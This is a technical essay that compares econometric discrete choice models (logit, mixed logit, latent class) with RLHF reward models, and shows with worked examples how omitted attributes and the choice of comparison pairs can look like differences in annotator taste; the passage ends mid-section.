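# Taste differences and unobserved attributes in reward models that learn their own features

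## Tastes, attributes and noise in choice models and reward models

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people choose one option from a few, such as the train or the car, or one electricity supplier or another. Economists fit these models to records of choices to estimate how much people care about price, speed or comfort, and how much people differ in this. A reward model does a similar job for the language models behind chatbots. People called annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward model to give the preferred response a higher score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

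Choice models and reward models share a formula but describe the options differently. An economist lists the attributes of each option, meaning the properties that affect how much people like it, and measures them before estimating anything. A reward model instead computes features from the text, which are numbers that each stand for one or more attributes. It often learns both the features and how much people care about them from the same comparisons. If such a model assigns different tastes to two annotators, the difference may be real, or it may come from an attribute that the features miss or blur. The comparisons alone may not be enough to tell which.

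### Random utility and the logit formula

Both models start from random utility. Person u gets from option i the utility

U = w_u · x_i + ε

Here x_i is the list of the option's attributes and w_u is the person's vector of weights, one per attribute. The dot product multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. The error ε covers everything else that affected the choice, such as an attribute that nobody recorded, a mood or a slip of the hand. The person picks the option with the highest utility, but a researcher observes only the pick.

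Getting from here to a probability takes an assumption about the errors. The usual one is that they are independent of each other and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Person u prefers i to j whenever the error on j exceeds the error on i by less than w_u · (x_i − x_j). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution, which has a simple closed form, and so

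P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_u · (x_i − x_j)))

This is the logit formula. A utility difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Anything that adds the same amount to both utilities cancels out, so we can infer only differences in utility from choices, not its level.

Replacing w_u · x_i with r(prompt, response), the utility of a response, gives the Bradley-Terry model, which was published in 1952 and which most reward models use. In this model, the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from Gumbel errors in the same way and later use the same expression as the training loss of a reward model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*,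 calls the RLHF formulation a binary logit model. The econometrician and the developer also fit their models the same way, by finding the weights or the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### People with different weights

The simplest logit model gives everyone the same weight vector, even if their preferences differ. Train (2010), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, describes anglers choosing among fishing sites, some of which have campgrounds. Some anglers like a campground because they can stay overnight, while others dislike the crowds and noise. A single weight for everyone could come out near zero and describe neither group. Economists use the term taste heterogeneity for stable differences in the weights that people place on the same attributes.

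Suppose three anglers choose between fishing sites that differ in two attributes, whether the site has a campground (1 or 0) and its fish stock (1 for thin, 2 for good). In the first pair, site A has a campground and a thin stock, and site B has no campground and a good stock. In the second pair, site C has a campground and a good stock, and site D has no campground and a thin stock.

| Angler | Weight on campground | Weight on fish stock | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing C over D |
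|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 12% | 50% |
| Carla | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

Economists have two common ways of letting the weights vary like this. In a mixed logit, the weights follow a distribution over the population. The researcher chooses its shape, often a bell curve for each weight, and estimates its centre and spread. The weights may also be correlated. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) give the example that buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. In a latent class model, people belong to a few unobserved groups, and the researcher estimates each group's weights and its share of the population. If Ana, Ben and Carla each stood for a third of all anglers, the table would describe a latent class model with three classes.

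In either model, the chance that a randomly drawn angler picks A is the average of the individual chances, here 32%. A plain logit that used the three anglers' average weights would give 27%, so a mixed logit is not equivalent to a plain logit with a margin of error around each weight.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. They treat the latent class model as a special case in which the weights take a finite number of values. The theorem concerns only choice probabilities, and fitting those well does not establish that the estimated weights are tastes. McFadden and Train say the varying weights may reflect differences in taste, or the whole model may simply be a flexible approximation. They also name two sources of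 unobserved variation, unmeasured characteristics of people and unrecorded features of options. A distribution of weights can absorb some of each, and in certain models random weights and a shared error term give exactly the same probabilities.

### What repeated choices add

Ben and Carla each have a 12% chance of choosing site A over site B, Ben because he avoids the campground and Carla because she just wants the fish. A researcher who saw each of them choose once, between A and B, could not tell them apart. The second pair separates them, because C has the better fish stock but also a campground, which bothers Ben but not Carla.

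Suppose a fourth angler arrives, and the researcher knows the three types and their equal shares but not which type the newcomer belongs to. The newcomer picks B over A, which gives Ana's type a probability of 13% and the other two 43% each. Then the newcomer picks D over C. For each type, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the two choices, then compares the products. Ben's type now has a probability of 79%, Carla's 19% and Ana's 2%. Further choices would reduce the remaining uncertainty, as long as the pairs vary the attributes in different combinations.

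The researcher uses the same step to estimate the types in the first place. The model multiplies one person's logit probabilities across all of that person's choices, and only then averages over the population. In the example, 18.6% of anglers would choose both B and D. If a different angler made each choice, the two choices would be unrelated, and the combination would occur 15.0% of the time. The difference of 3.6 percentage points reflects something stable in the person, which can't be detected in a data set with one choice per person. Revelt and Train built on this in *Households’ Choice of Electricity Supplier*, where they extended their earlier procedures for estimating how tastes vary over a population to the tastes of individual customers.

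"Something stable in the person" is deliberately vague. In the example, it can only be the weights on campgrounds and fish, because the example includes no other attributes. Real anglers might also have a stable dislike of long drives, which would make each angler's choices correlated in the same way.

### Where a reward model's features come from

In the fishing example, x_i is a pair of columns in a spreadsheet. Somebody decided that campgrounds matter and recorded whether each site has one as a 1 or a 0. The researcher may have left out a column that matters, but the meaning of the included columns does not change during estimation.

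A reward model replaces x_i with φ(prompt, response), the output of a neural network. A language model turns a text into lists of numbers as it processes it, layer by layer, and a developer can use one of these lists, called an embedding, as a summary of the whole text. Texts that the network treats alike get similar embeddings, but no single number in an embedding is labelled "polite" or "accurate". Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer removes the final layer, which predicts the next word, from a pretrained language model and adds a scalar head, a small component that turns the embedding into one score. In the simplest case the head is linear. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, the same operation as w_u · x_i. Fitting the head alone is then a logistic regression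 on the differences between two embeddings. Embeddings are much larger than the two attributes in the angler example. Those that Liu and colleagues list range from 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3.

Developers often train the network and the head together on the comparisons, as Liu and colleagues note, so each label adjusts both the weights in the head and the network that produces the features. If the developer froze the network and fitted only the head, the features would stay fixed, though still unnamed. With joint training, when the model gives a low probability to a choice that an annotator made, training can reduce the loss by putting more weight on an existing feature or by changing what the feature measures, whereas an economist's software can only change the weight.

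*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a small example of how the embedding limits a reward model. One prompt has three responses, which are described by two yes-or-no attributes. The first response has only the first attribute, the second has only the second, and the third has both. Pooled over annotators, people prefer the first response to the second two times in three, the second to the third two times in three, and the third to the first two times in three. If the embedding records only the first attribute, the first and third responses have the same embedding and must get the same score. The model therefore predicts a 50% split between them, although annotators prefer the third two times in three. No choice of weights can fix this, because the embedding omits the only attribute on which the two responses differ.

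With both attributes in the embedding, all three responses are distinct, but the model still fails because the pooled preferences form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The features are complete here, and the failure comes from describing many people's pooled judgements with a single score. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss of any such reward model, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices, is exactly the sum of two parts, one from information the embedding discards and one from preferences that no single score can represent. Their result takes the true choice probabilities for each pair as given. A developer with one label per pair doesn't know those probabilities and sees only that the model predicts some labels badly.

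Most reward models in this form have no personal weights and fit one score to everybody's labels. Rawat points out that the resulting summary depends on who did the labelling, which pairs they saw and which loss the developer used, so it is not a neutral "human preference". An obvious remedy is to give each annotator a weight vector over shared features, as factorized reward models do. The reward model then closely resembles a mixed logit, except that its attributes are estimated.

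### Two annotators and one pair of responses

Zeng and colleagues illustrate preference data with an example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response is a courteous draft that apologises, mentions unexpected challenges and promises a new date. The other tells the student to say that they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it. The annotator prefers the courteous draft. Suppose a second annotator picks the blunt one, and the reward model's features capture politeness and brevity reasonably well.

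The two annotators may weigh the same attributes differently. For example, both may notice that one response is politer and the other shorter, but the second annotator cares more about brevity. Economists call this taste heterogeneity, and a separate weight vector for each annotator would describe it correctly.

Or the second annotator may be responding to something the features don't capture. The courteous draft has the student plead "unexpected challenges" whether or not there were any, and the annotator may object to the ready-made excuse. Honesty is then an omitted attribute. The annotators must still differ in whether they noticed the excuse or how much they minded it, since otherwise it would have pushed them in the same direction. But a model without a feature for honesty can only fit the choice using the features it has, and may wrongly attribute a taste for brevity to the annotator.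 The error would show up on a pair where the honest response is the longer one.

Two annotators may also disagree because one of them made a mistake. Under the logit formula, a person whose utility favours the courteous draft by 1 still picks the blunt one 27% of the time, and two annotators with identical weights and that same utility difference would disagree 39% of the time. People also differ in how consistently they choose, which economists call differences in scale. Hess and Train show that the standard models cannot separate these differences from other reasons for a person's weights to be large or small together.

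The second annotator's single label fits all of these accounts, but the developer would respond differently to each: give that annotator a personal weight on brevity, add an honesty feature for all annotators, or leave the model unchanged.

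## How an omitted attribute looks like a difference in taste

When two annotators disagree about the same pair of emails, something about them must differ, even if one of them only made a mistake. But annotators who judge different pairs can seem to differ in taste when their tastes are identical. Their estimated weights can differ because an attribute that the model omits may rise with a measured attribute in one person's pairs and fall with it in another's.

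Alternatively, annotators may really have different tastes for the omitted attribute, but the researcher attributes the difference to whichever measured attribute is correlated with the omitted one. Both situations can produce exactly the same estimates.

### Identical tastes, different pairs

Suppose that every annotator gets the following utility from a response:

U = b x + g z + ε

Here x is the length of the response and z is its correctness. The weights b and g are the same for everyone. The model has a feature for length but none for correctness. For a pair of responses, Δx is the difference in length and Δz is the difference in correctness.

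Now suppose that in the pairs that annotator u judges, Δz = d_u Δx. The slope d_u is the amount by which correctness changes, in that annotator's pairs, when length rises by one unit. It is a property of the material and has nothing to do with the annotator's preferences. Substituting it into the utility difference gives

b Δx + g Δz = (b + g d_u) Δx

A model with length as its only feature will therefore fit the weight b + g d_u. Everyone shares b and g, so only the slope varies between annotators, and

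variance of the fitted weights = g² × variance of d_u

Econometricians call the term g d_u omitted-variable bias. They usually treat it as one error in one coefficient. Here each annotator has a separate bias, so differences in bias look like differences in taste. If all annotators had the same slope, their weights would be wrong by the same amount and no false difference would appear.

Suppose b = 0 and g = 2, so nobody cares about length and everybody cares about correctness. Group A judges answers to maths problems, where longer responses tend to show more working and contain fewer mistakes. In its pairs, the difference in correctness is +0.5 times the difference in length. Group B judges answers to factual questions, where longer responses tend to add false claims, and the multiplier is −0.5. The fitted length weight is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = +1 for group A and −1 for group B. A response one unit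 longer than the other wins 73% of the time in group A and 27% in group B. A researcher fitting a latent class model with two classes will find one class that likes long responses and another that likes short ones.

A good fit doesn't rule out this mistake. Researchers usually compare models by log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities a model gives to the recorded choices, where values closer to zero are better. With 1,000 comparisons, half from each group, in which the responses always differ by one unit of length, a model with one length weight for everyone gets a log-likelihood of about −693. Using separate length weights for the two groups raises it to about −582, a large improvement. The true model, with correctness as a feature and one weight for everyone, also gets about −582, because it gives every choice the same probability as the model with separate length weights does.

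Repeated choices by the same annotator do not reveal the omitted attribute either. An annotator drawn at random from the two groups picks the longer response twice in a row 30% of the time, against 25% if the two choices were unrelated. The same kind of correlation revealed stable tastes among the anglers, but here it arises because each annotator keeps receiving the same type of question. Someone who picks the longer response in seven out of ten such pairs has a 98% probability of belonging to the class that "likes long", and more labels of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident that the annotators differ in taste.

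Mixed logit has the same problem. Suppose everyone mildly likes length, with b = 0.5, and the slopes d_u follow a bell curve over annotators with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. With g = 2, the fitted length weights follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. About 31% of these weights are negative, so the researcher would conclude that almost a third of annotators dislike length. An experimenter who composes the options can make every d_u zero, but the slopes may not be zero when a developer collects labels on whatever responses a language model wrote.

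### When correctness follows length only roughly

The results above are exact because Δz is a fixed multiple of Δx within each annotator's pairs. The utility difference is then also a multiple of Δx, and the choice probabilities keep the logit form. In real responses, the relationship would be Δz = d_u Δx + v, where v varies from pair to pair.

Suppose that in group A, v is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. When two responses differ in length by one unit, the utility difference is then either 2 or 0, instead of always 1. The longer response wins 88% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, or 69% on average, which corresponds to a length weight of 0.80. When the lengths differ by two units, the longer response wins 84% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.84. No single weight fits both, so a logit in length is now only an approximation, and both weights are below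 the true value of 1. If v is +1.5 or −1.5 instead, the longer response wins only 55% of the one-unit pairs, and the weight that fits them falls to 0.20.

The weights shrink because a logit model measures utility in units of its error term. When the omitted attribute adds variation that the model can't explain, each measured attribute counts for less relative to the noise. This happens even if the omitted attribute is unrelated to length. (Linear regression is more forgiving, since leaving out an unrelated variable does not bias its other coefficients.)

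Scatter can therefore make two annotators with the same tastes look different. Even with the same slope, they would get length weights of 0.80 and 0.20 if correctness scattered more widely in the second person's pairs. With several features, all of the second person's weights would tend to be smaller, and that person would look less consistent.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared models on ten sets of survey choices. Models that allowed for differences in scale beat the usual mixed logit on all ten, according to two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Scale accounted for much more of the improvement in fit for choices about medical procedures and mobile phones than for choices about pizza delivery, holidays or charge cards. Fiebig and colleagues tentatively suggest that scale matters more when the options are complex. Omitted attributes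 could also explain the pattern if people read more into the description of a medical test than into that of a pizza delivery, but this is a guess.

### Travellers who seem to enjoy long journeys

Transport economists have found false tastes when estimating the value of travel time, the amount a person would pay to shorten a trip. They calculate it by dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost. When they let the weight on time vary between people, the estimates often include some travellers with a positive weight, who would apparently pay for a longer journey.

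Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, doubt that most travellers who appear to like spending time travelling really do. In their examples, one commuter walks to work through a scenic park because the shorter route follows a congested and polluted street, and another person drives to the shops for comfort even though bus lanes make the bus quicker. If the model has no attribute for scenery or comfort, both people appear to like the extra travel time.

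They also cite an earlier simulation in which leaving out attributes of this kind reversed the sign of coefficients in a plain logit. In a mixed logit, the omission could produce significant differences in taste even though the simulated travellers all had the same weights. This directly supports the mechanism in the length example, but the data were artificial, so the researchers decided how strongly the omitted attribute was correlated with the measured one.

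In their own simulation, Hess and colleagues found another source of false tastes that involves no omitted attribute. They took the attributes of 4,306 real observations of travel between Toronto and Montreal and generated choices from invented tastes. No simulated traveller had a positive weight on time, and about one in six had a weight of exactly zero. A mixed logit that assumed a bell curve for the time weight still put 12.4% of travellers above zero, because a symmetric curve that fits the negative weights of the majority also extends past zero. This model had the best log-likelihood of the four they tried. A small group of annotators with apparently perverse tastes may therefore result only from the shape of the distribution that the researcher assumed.

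If positive weights persist under a more flexible shape, they recommend adding whatever attributes might be correlated with travel time or, failing that, no longer calling the coefficient a travel-time coefficient. They also suggest treating different values of time for car and train as a warning sign that the model lacks some attribute of the journey, because at a given moment an hour is worth the same to a person in either. The same reasoning is weaker for answer length. An annotator whose length weight is positive on maths problems and negative on factual questions may be reacting to correctness, but may also reasonably want long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

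### Different tastes for the omitted attribute

Now suppose that all annotators judge the same kind of material but disagree about an attribute that the model omits. Caveats are a plausible example, since some readers want them and others find them tiresome. Again, nobody cares about length itself. Caveats take up space, so in everyone's pairs the difference in caveats is +0.5 times the difference in length. Half the annotators, group C, have a weight of +2 on caveats, and the other half, group D, have −2.

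| Omitted attribute | Group | Slope on length | Weight on omitted attribute | Fitted length weight | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A | +0.5 | +2 | +1 | 73% |
| Correctness | B | −0.5 | +2 | −1 | 27% |
| Caveats | C | +0.5 | +2 | +1 | 73% |
| Caveats | D | +0.5 | −2 | −1 | 27% |

A researcher who saw only lengths and choices would find the same two classes in groups C and D as in groups A and B, even though groups C and D want different things. A developer who gave group C longer responses and group D shorter ones would usually please both, at least until the language model learned to write long responses without caveats. The same policy would not help groups A and B, because everyone in them wants correct answers.

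Real annotators could differ in their taste for length, in their taste for the omitted attribute and in their material, all at once. The fitted weight is then b_u + g_u d_u. If the three quantities are independent of each other over annotators, the variance of the fitted weight is

Var(b) + ḡ² Var(d) + d̄² Var(g) + Var(g) Var(d)

where ḡ and d̄ are the averages of g_u and d_u. The term Var(b) is the true difference in taste for length. The next term, ḡ² Var(d), comes from differences in material and would be there if everyone had the same tastes. The term d̄² Var(g) comes from different tastes for the omitted attribute. The product at the end is easy to overlook, because it can be large even when the average annotator is indifferent to caveats and caveats are on average unrelated to length. A mixed logit on length estimates the sum of the four terms and gives no indication of their sizes.

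Independence is a strong assumption. A developer might send medical questions to annotators with medical training, who may also care more than others about caveats. Then g_u and d_u are correlated, and the variance has additional terms.

### Random weights and shared error terms

Economists can also represent an unmeasured attribute without including a taste for it in the model. They add an error component, a random term shared by several options, which makes their utilities rise and fall together for a given person. In the standard example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses red. If the three options are equally attractive, a plain logit predicts that a third of commuters will use each, even though the paint gives drivers no reason to switch to the bus. The prediction is wrong because the logit treats the errors for the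 two buses as independent. If the researcher correlates them by adding a random term that both buses share, red buses draw their passengers mostly from blue ones. But Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005) point out in *Mixed GEV modelling of mode-choice* that this correlation could arise simply because some people like buses more than others do.

We can see how close the two descriptions are by working out the covariance each implies between two options' utilities. This covariance is positive if people who like one option more than average also tend to like the other more than average.

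Start with random weights. Write person u's weight vector as w̄ + m_u, where w̄ is the average and m_u is the person's deviation from it. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the deviations, a table that holds the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair of weights. The utility of option i is

U_i = w̄ · x_i + m_u · x_i + ε_i

The average part is the same for everyone and the errors ε are independent, so only the deviations make two utilities move together. For two different options i and j,

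Cov(U_i, U_j) = x_i′ Σ x_j

The prime turns the column of attributes into a row, so the product is a single number. With one feature whose weight has variance σ², the formula reduces to σ² x_i x_j.

Now give everyone the same weights and add an error component for the attribute z:

U_i = w̄ · x_i + s η_u z_i + ε_i

Here η_u is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn once for each person, and s sets its size. The covariance is

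Cov(U_i, U_j) = s² z_i z_j

With one feature, if z is a fixed multiple of x (z_i = d x_i), a random weight with standard deviation σ = s|d| gives every pair of options the same covariance as the error component does. If the random weight and η_u also follow the same type of distribution, such as a bell curve, the two models predict identical choice probabilities.

Suppose three responses have lengths of 1, 2 and 4 units and contain 0.5, 1 and 2 units of caveats. A random length weight with σ = 1 gives covariances of 2 between the first and second responses, 4 between the first and third, and 8 between the second and third. An error component for caveats with s = 2 gives the same three values. If the third response had no caveats but the same length, the random length weight would still give covariances of 4 and 8 with the other two responses, while the error component would give 0. A researcher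 could therefore find evidence for one explanation over the other only in a data set with some long responses that lack caveats, and would also need to know which responses those are.

The same formulas apply to pairwise comparisons if we replace the attributes of two options with the differences Δx and Δz in two pairs that one annotator judged.

With several features, an exact match requires only that z be a weighted sum of them, z_i = d · x_i. The matching covariance matrix is then Σ = s² d d′, so the weights on all the features vary together across people. The weighted-sum requirement is easy to meet when the features come from an embedding, since even the small version of GPT-2 has 768 of them. On a few hundred pairs, some weighted sum of 768 features will almost always reproduce any omitted attribute exactly, though it may not do so on new responses.

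Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, state the equivalence in general form. They write the random part of utility as μ · z_i, where z_i is a list of observed variables and μ is a vector of random terms with mean zero. If z_i is the same list as x_i, the model has random weights. A variable only in x_i has the same weight for everyone, while a variable only in z_i has a weight that varies across people but averages zero. They conclude that the difference between the two models "is entirely interpretation".

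Brownstone and Train wanted to forecast demand for new kinds of car, using a survey in which Californian households chose among vehicles that ran on petrol, electricity, methanol or natural gas. The interpretation hardly matters for forecasting, as long as the model correctly predicts which cars lose buyers to the electric one, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what an individual annotator likes. Brownstone and Train also mention models by Elrod and by Erdem that estimate the z_i from the choices instead of observing them. Those models are much closer to a reward model that learns its own features.

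Fiebig and colleagues repeat a remark by their coauthor Keane that the plain logit treats heterogeneity asymmetrically. Everyone has the same weights on the attributes that the researcher has measured. The error term differs between people, and one way to justify it is to suppose that they have different tastes for the attributes that the researcher has not measured. On this reading, whether the model assumes that people share a taste for an attribute depends on whether the researcher measured it. Adding a column for campgrounds to a plain logit changes the assumption from anglers having different tastes for campgrounds to all of them having the same taste. The same is true of a reward model that fits one score to everybody's labels.

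Keane's reading is limited because the logit draws a new error for every option in every choice and therefore cannot represent a stable taste for an unmeasured attribute, such as a lasting dislike of caveats.

### Estimating both at once

If taste differences in a model can absorb the effects of unobserved attributes, and vice versa, one response is to include both in the same model. Greene and Hensher (2006), in *Heteroscedastic Control for Random Coefficients and Error Components in Mixed Logit*, do this for commuters in Sydney who each made ten hypothetical choices. Their model has random weights on measured attributes and error components that groups of transport modes can share. To estimate it, they assume that the weights and error components are independent. They also note that any remaining differences between people end up in the ordinary error term, along with the effects of specification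 mistakes, such as fixing a weight that should vary.

Hess and colleagues show how adding a second explanation affects the estimated tastes. They used a survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train that would have run at up to 500 km/h between Swiss cities. Each respondent made nine hypothetical choices between the car, the existing railway and the Swissmetro, although only car owners could choose the car. The analysis covers 6,870 choices by commuters and business travellers. The main attributes were cost, travel time and the interval between trains, and the models also included the type of seat, the traveller's age and season tickets.

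They used nested logit models to represent shared unobserved attributes. A nested logit groups similar options into nests and lets the errors within each nest be correlated, much as an error component does. A cross-nested model lets an option belong to two nests. They then fitted versions with and without random weights.

| Model | Options with correlated errors | Weights that vary over people | Log-likelihood |
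|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | None | 0 | −5,328 |
| Nested logit | Car and rail | 0 | −5,206 |
| Mixed logit | None | 5 | −5,099 |
| Mixed nested logit | Car and rail | 4 | −5,026 |
| Mixed cross-nested logit | Car and rail, rail and Swissmetro | 1 | −5,086 |

In the nested logit, the unobserved parts of the utilities of car and rail had a correlation of about 0.8. Car and rail already existed and Swissmetro did not, so people may have differed in how they felt about a hypothetical train as such. The mixed logit ignores this correlation, and five of its weights varied significantly across travellers: the three on travel time by car, rail and Swissmetro, and those on seat type and on age for rail.

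When Hess and colleagues combined the two models, the variation in the weight on rail travel time was no longer significant. In the mixed logit, giving every traveller the same weight had lowered the log-likelihood by 7.2 units, a drop that chance alone would produce less than one time in a thousand. The correlation between car and rail barely changed. Tastes in seating varied less in the combined model. The mixed logit implied that 42% of travellers preferred aircraft-style seats on the Swissmetro to first-class rail seats, while the combined model's estimates imply about 33%.

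In the mixed cross-nested model, only the weight on car travel time still varied, but this is weak evidence against taste differences. Hess and colleagues had serious trouble estimating it and attribute the result partly to the model's complexity. The model also fits worse than the mixed nested logit, which has more varying weights and fewer nests.

They see the lost variation in the weight on rail travel time as a sign that the mixed logit may have represented correlation as variation in taste, and they recommend estimating both together whenever the source of the unexplained variation is unclear. But nobody knows the true tastes in real data, so a variation that loses significance when another term enters the model may have been false, or the data may be too limited to show two real effects at once. Four of the five differences in taste remained significant, so most of the apparent taste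 variation was not a by-product of the correlation between car and rail. It could still reflect omitted attributes that vary within each mode, such as how crowded a particular train is.

The same three named options came up throughout the Swiss survey, so the researchers could guess that car and rail had something in common without measuring what it was. Reward models lack this advantage because responses to prompts are mostly new texts. To add a shared error term, a developer would first have to identify which responses share the unmeasured attribute, and a developer who could do that would already have most of the missing feature.

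## What designed choice experiments hold fixed and preference annotation does not

In the length example, annotators with identical tastes seemed to differ because they compared different pairs. Economists can prevent this in stated-choice experiments, where people choose between hypothetical products that exist only as descriptions the economists wrote. The Swissmetro and Sydney commute surveys were both stated-choice experiments. Developers who ask annotators to compare chatbot responses control much less of what the annotators see.

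### How an experimenter builds the questions

In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Pérez-Troncoso (2020) builds an experiment about a medicine. The researcher starts with a long list of attributes from earlier studies and experts, then discards some and merges others. About 70% of discrete choice experiments use three to seven attributes. The medicine has five, and the researcher decides which levels each can take.

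| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | 80%, 90%, 100% |
| Side effects | Nausea in 1 of 10,000 patients, none |
| Dose | Once a day, once a week, once a month |
| Administration | Oral, injection |
| Price per month | €100, €150, €200 |

These levels give 108 possible medicines and 5,778 possible pairs, too many for any respondent to compare. Each combination of price and efficacy occurs 12 times among the 108 medicines, so the two attributes are orthogonal, meaning that a medicine's price does not help predict its efficacy.

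The researcher then looks for a small set of questions that comes close to the same balance. Software starts from a random set, switches levels around and compares successive versions by their D-error, which summarises how imprecisely the answers will determine the weights. The D-error tends to be high when two attributes move together, because it is then hard to tell from the choices which one people responded to. It also depends on the weights themselves, which are still unknown, so the researcher first runs a small pilot and uses its estimates to improve the design.

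The survey in the guide has 16 questions, each offering two medicines and the option of taking neither. The researcher can divide the questions into two blocks of eight and randomly assign each respondent to one block.

### What the design prevents

The hypothetical medicine has no properties beyond its description, so the researcher's five columns are a complete and exact record of what respondents saw, and no column serves as a proxy for an unmeasured attribute.

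The researcher also sets the attribute levels, including price, so price does not depend on anything hidden. In a shop, better products usually cost more, and a buyer who pays extra for quality may seem not to mind high prices. In *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022) therefore give each product one unobserved characteristic and allow price to be correlated with it in any way. They must recover this characteristic from market shares before they can work out how tastes vary. Even then, the data determine the distribution of tastes only weakly, which they suggest may explain some of the numerical trouble economists have with such models.

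Orthogonality protects against a researcher's own omissions. If the researcher forgets to include efficacy when fitting the model, the other weights shrink somewhat, as they do in any logit with extra unexplained variation. But the effect of efficacy does not end up in the weight on price. In the notation of the length example, the slope d_u is zero.

If all respondents answer the same questions, any remaining correlation and the scatter are the same for everyone. Two people with identical tastes then get the same weights apart from chance, even if those weights are wrong.

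Splitting the questions into blocks can undo this. Efficacy might rise with price in the first block and fall with it in the second, so that the two are uncorrelated over all 16 questions but correlated in the eight that each person answers. An analyst who left efficacy out of the model would then find two groups with apparently different attitudes to price. If people are assigned to blocks at random, this mistake is easy to catch, because the apparent tastes would differ between the blocks, while real tastes should have about the same distribution in both.

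Finally, each respondent answers several questions. As with the anglers, this separates a stable preference from a slip of the hand.

### When choices determine the distribution of tastes

Economists say that a distribution of weights is identified if no other distribution would predict the same choices in a perfect experiment with unlimited data. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved that the distribution is identified for the mixed logit, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the weights. Small changes in the attributes are enough, so the researcher does not need to offer medicines at extreme prices.

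A designed choice experiment cannot always detect taste differences. Suppose half of all patients prefer injections to pills by 1 unit of utility and the other half prefer pills by the same amount. If a researcher asks each patient to choose once between two medicines that differ only in this way, each medicine gets half the choices. The same would happen if every patient were indifferent, so the researcher cannot tell which is the case.

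Varying the price can distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. If the injection's price rises enough to lower its utility by 1 for everyone, 31% of the divided population choose it, compared with 27% of the indifferent one. Asking each patient the original question twice also works, since patients in the divided population would repeat their answers more often.

The proof by Fox and colleagues uses the logit formula, which assumes a known distribution for the errors. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) drops that assumption and requires other conditions instead. The attributes must vary continuously, at least over a small range, and each must belong to a single option, so that raising the price of one medicine leaves the utility of the other unchanged. The options must compete with each other, and the attributes must matter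 to people. The researcher must also fix the scale by making an assumption about one of the weights, because choices determine only relative weights.

People's weights on the listed attributes must also be independent of how much they like each option for other reasons. Allen and Rehbeck call this condition restrictive, though it is standard in applied work. It would fail if the experimenter told respondents which medicine was an injection but left this out of the model, and the patients who disliked injections also worried most about price.

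The researcher must also know what share of the whole population would choose each option at given levels of the attributes. If the attributes vary independently of people's tastes and of the errors, the recorded shares are the ones the researcher needs. An experimenter ensures this independence by assigning the questions at random. Without it, the researcher has to reconstruct the shares, for example with an instrument, which is a variable that moves the price but is unrelated to anything unobserved that affects the choice.

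Real experiments meet these conditions only roughly. The price of the medicine takes three values instead of varying continuously, so the researcher still has to assume a shape for the distribution of weights.

All these results also assume that the researcher has measured the attributes correctly. In the length example, data on groups A and B with repeated choices would determine the distribution of the length weights, even though those weights are not tastes for length. Independence fails there because the error includes correctness, which varies with length within each group.

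### What respondents read into a description

An experimenter controls the description of a medicine but not what people infer from it. A respondent may assume that the maker of a more expensive medicine has tested it more thoroughly, although the survey contains no information about testing.

Suppose an extra €50 a month lowers everyone's utility by 1, and everyone puts a weight of 2 on thorough testing. Half the respondents infer nothing from the price. The other half believe that each extra €50 buys half a unit of testing, which exactly makes up for the cost. The researcher will find one group with a price weight of −1 and another with a weight of 0, and may conclude that half the population does not care about money. The omitted-variable formula still applies, but the slope now describes a belief about how testing varies with price, which no arrangement of the questions can remove.

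The researcher could list testing as a sixth attribute. But Pérez-Troncoso recommends a short list to avoid confusing respondents, and notes that each answer provides less information as the list grows. People may also skip some of a long list.

### Ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

Economists call ignoring an attribute when making a choice "attribute non-attendance". They often estimate it with a latent class model in which each attribute has two possible weights, one that the researcher estimates and one fixed at zero. They interpret the share of people with a weight of zero as the share who ignored the attribute. Some results are hard to believe, including one study in which 90% of respondents apparently ignored cost.

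Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that the zero class also includes people who care a little about the attribute. Because the model allows only two weights, someone who cares slightly about the fare may fit better at zero than at the weight of a person who cares a great deal.

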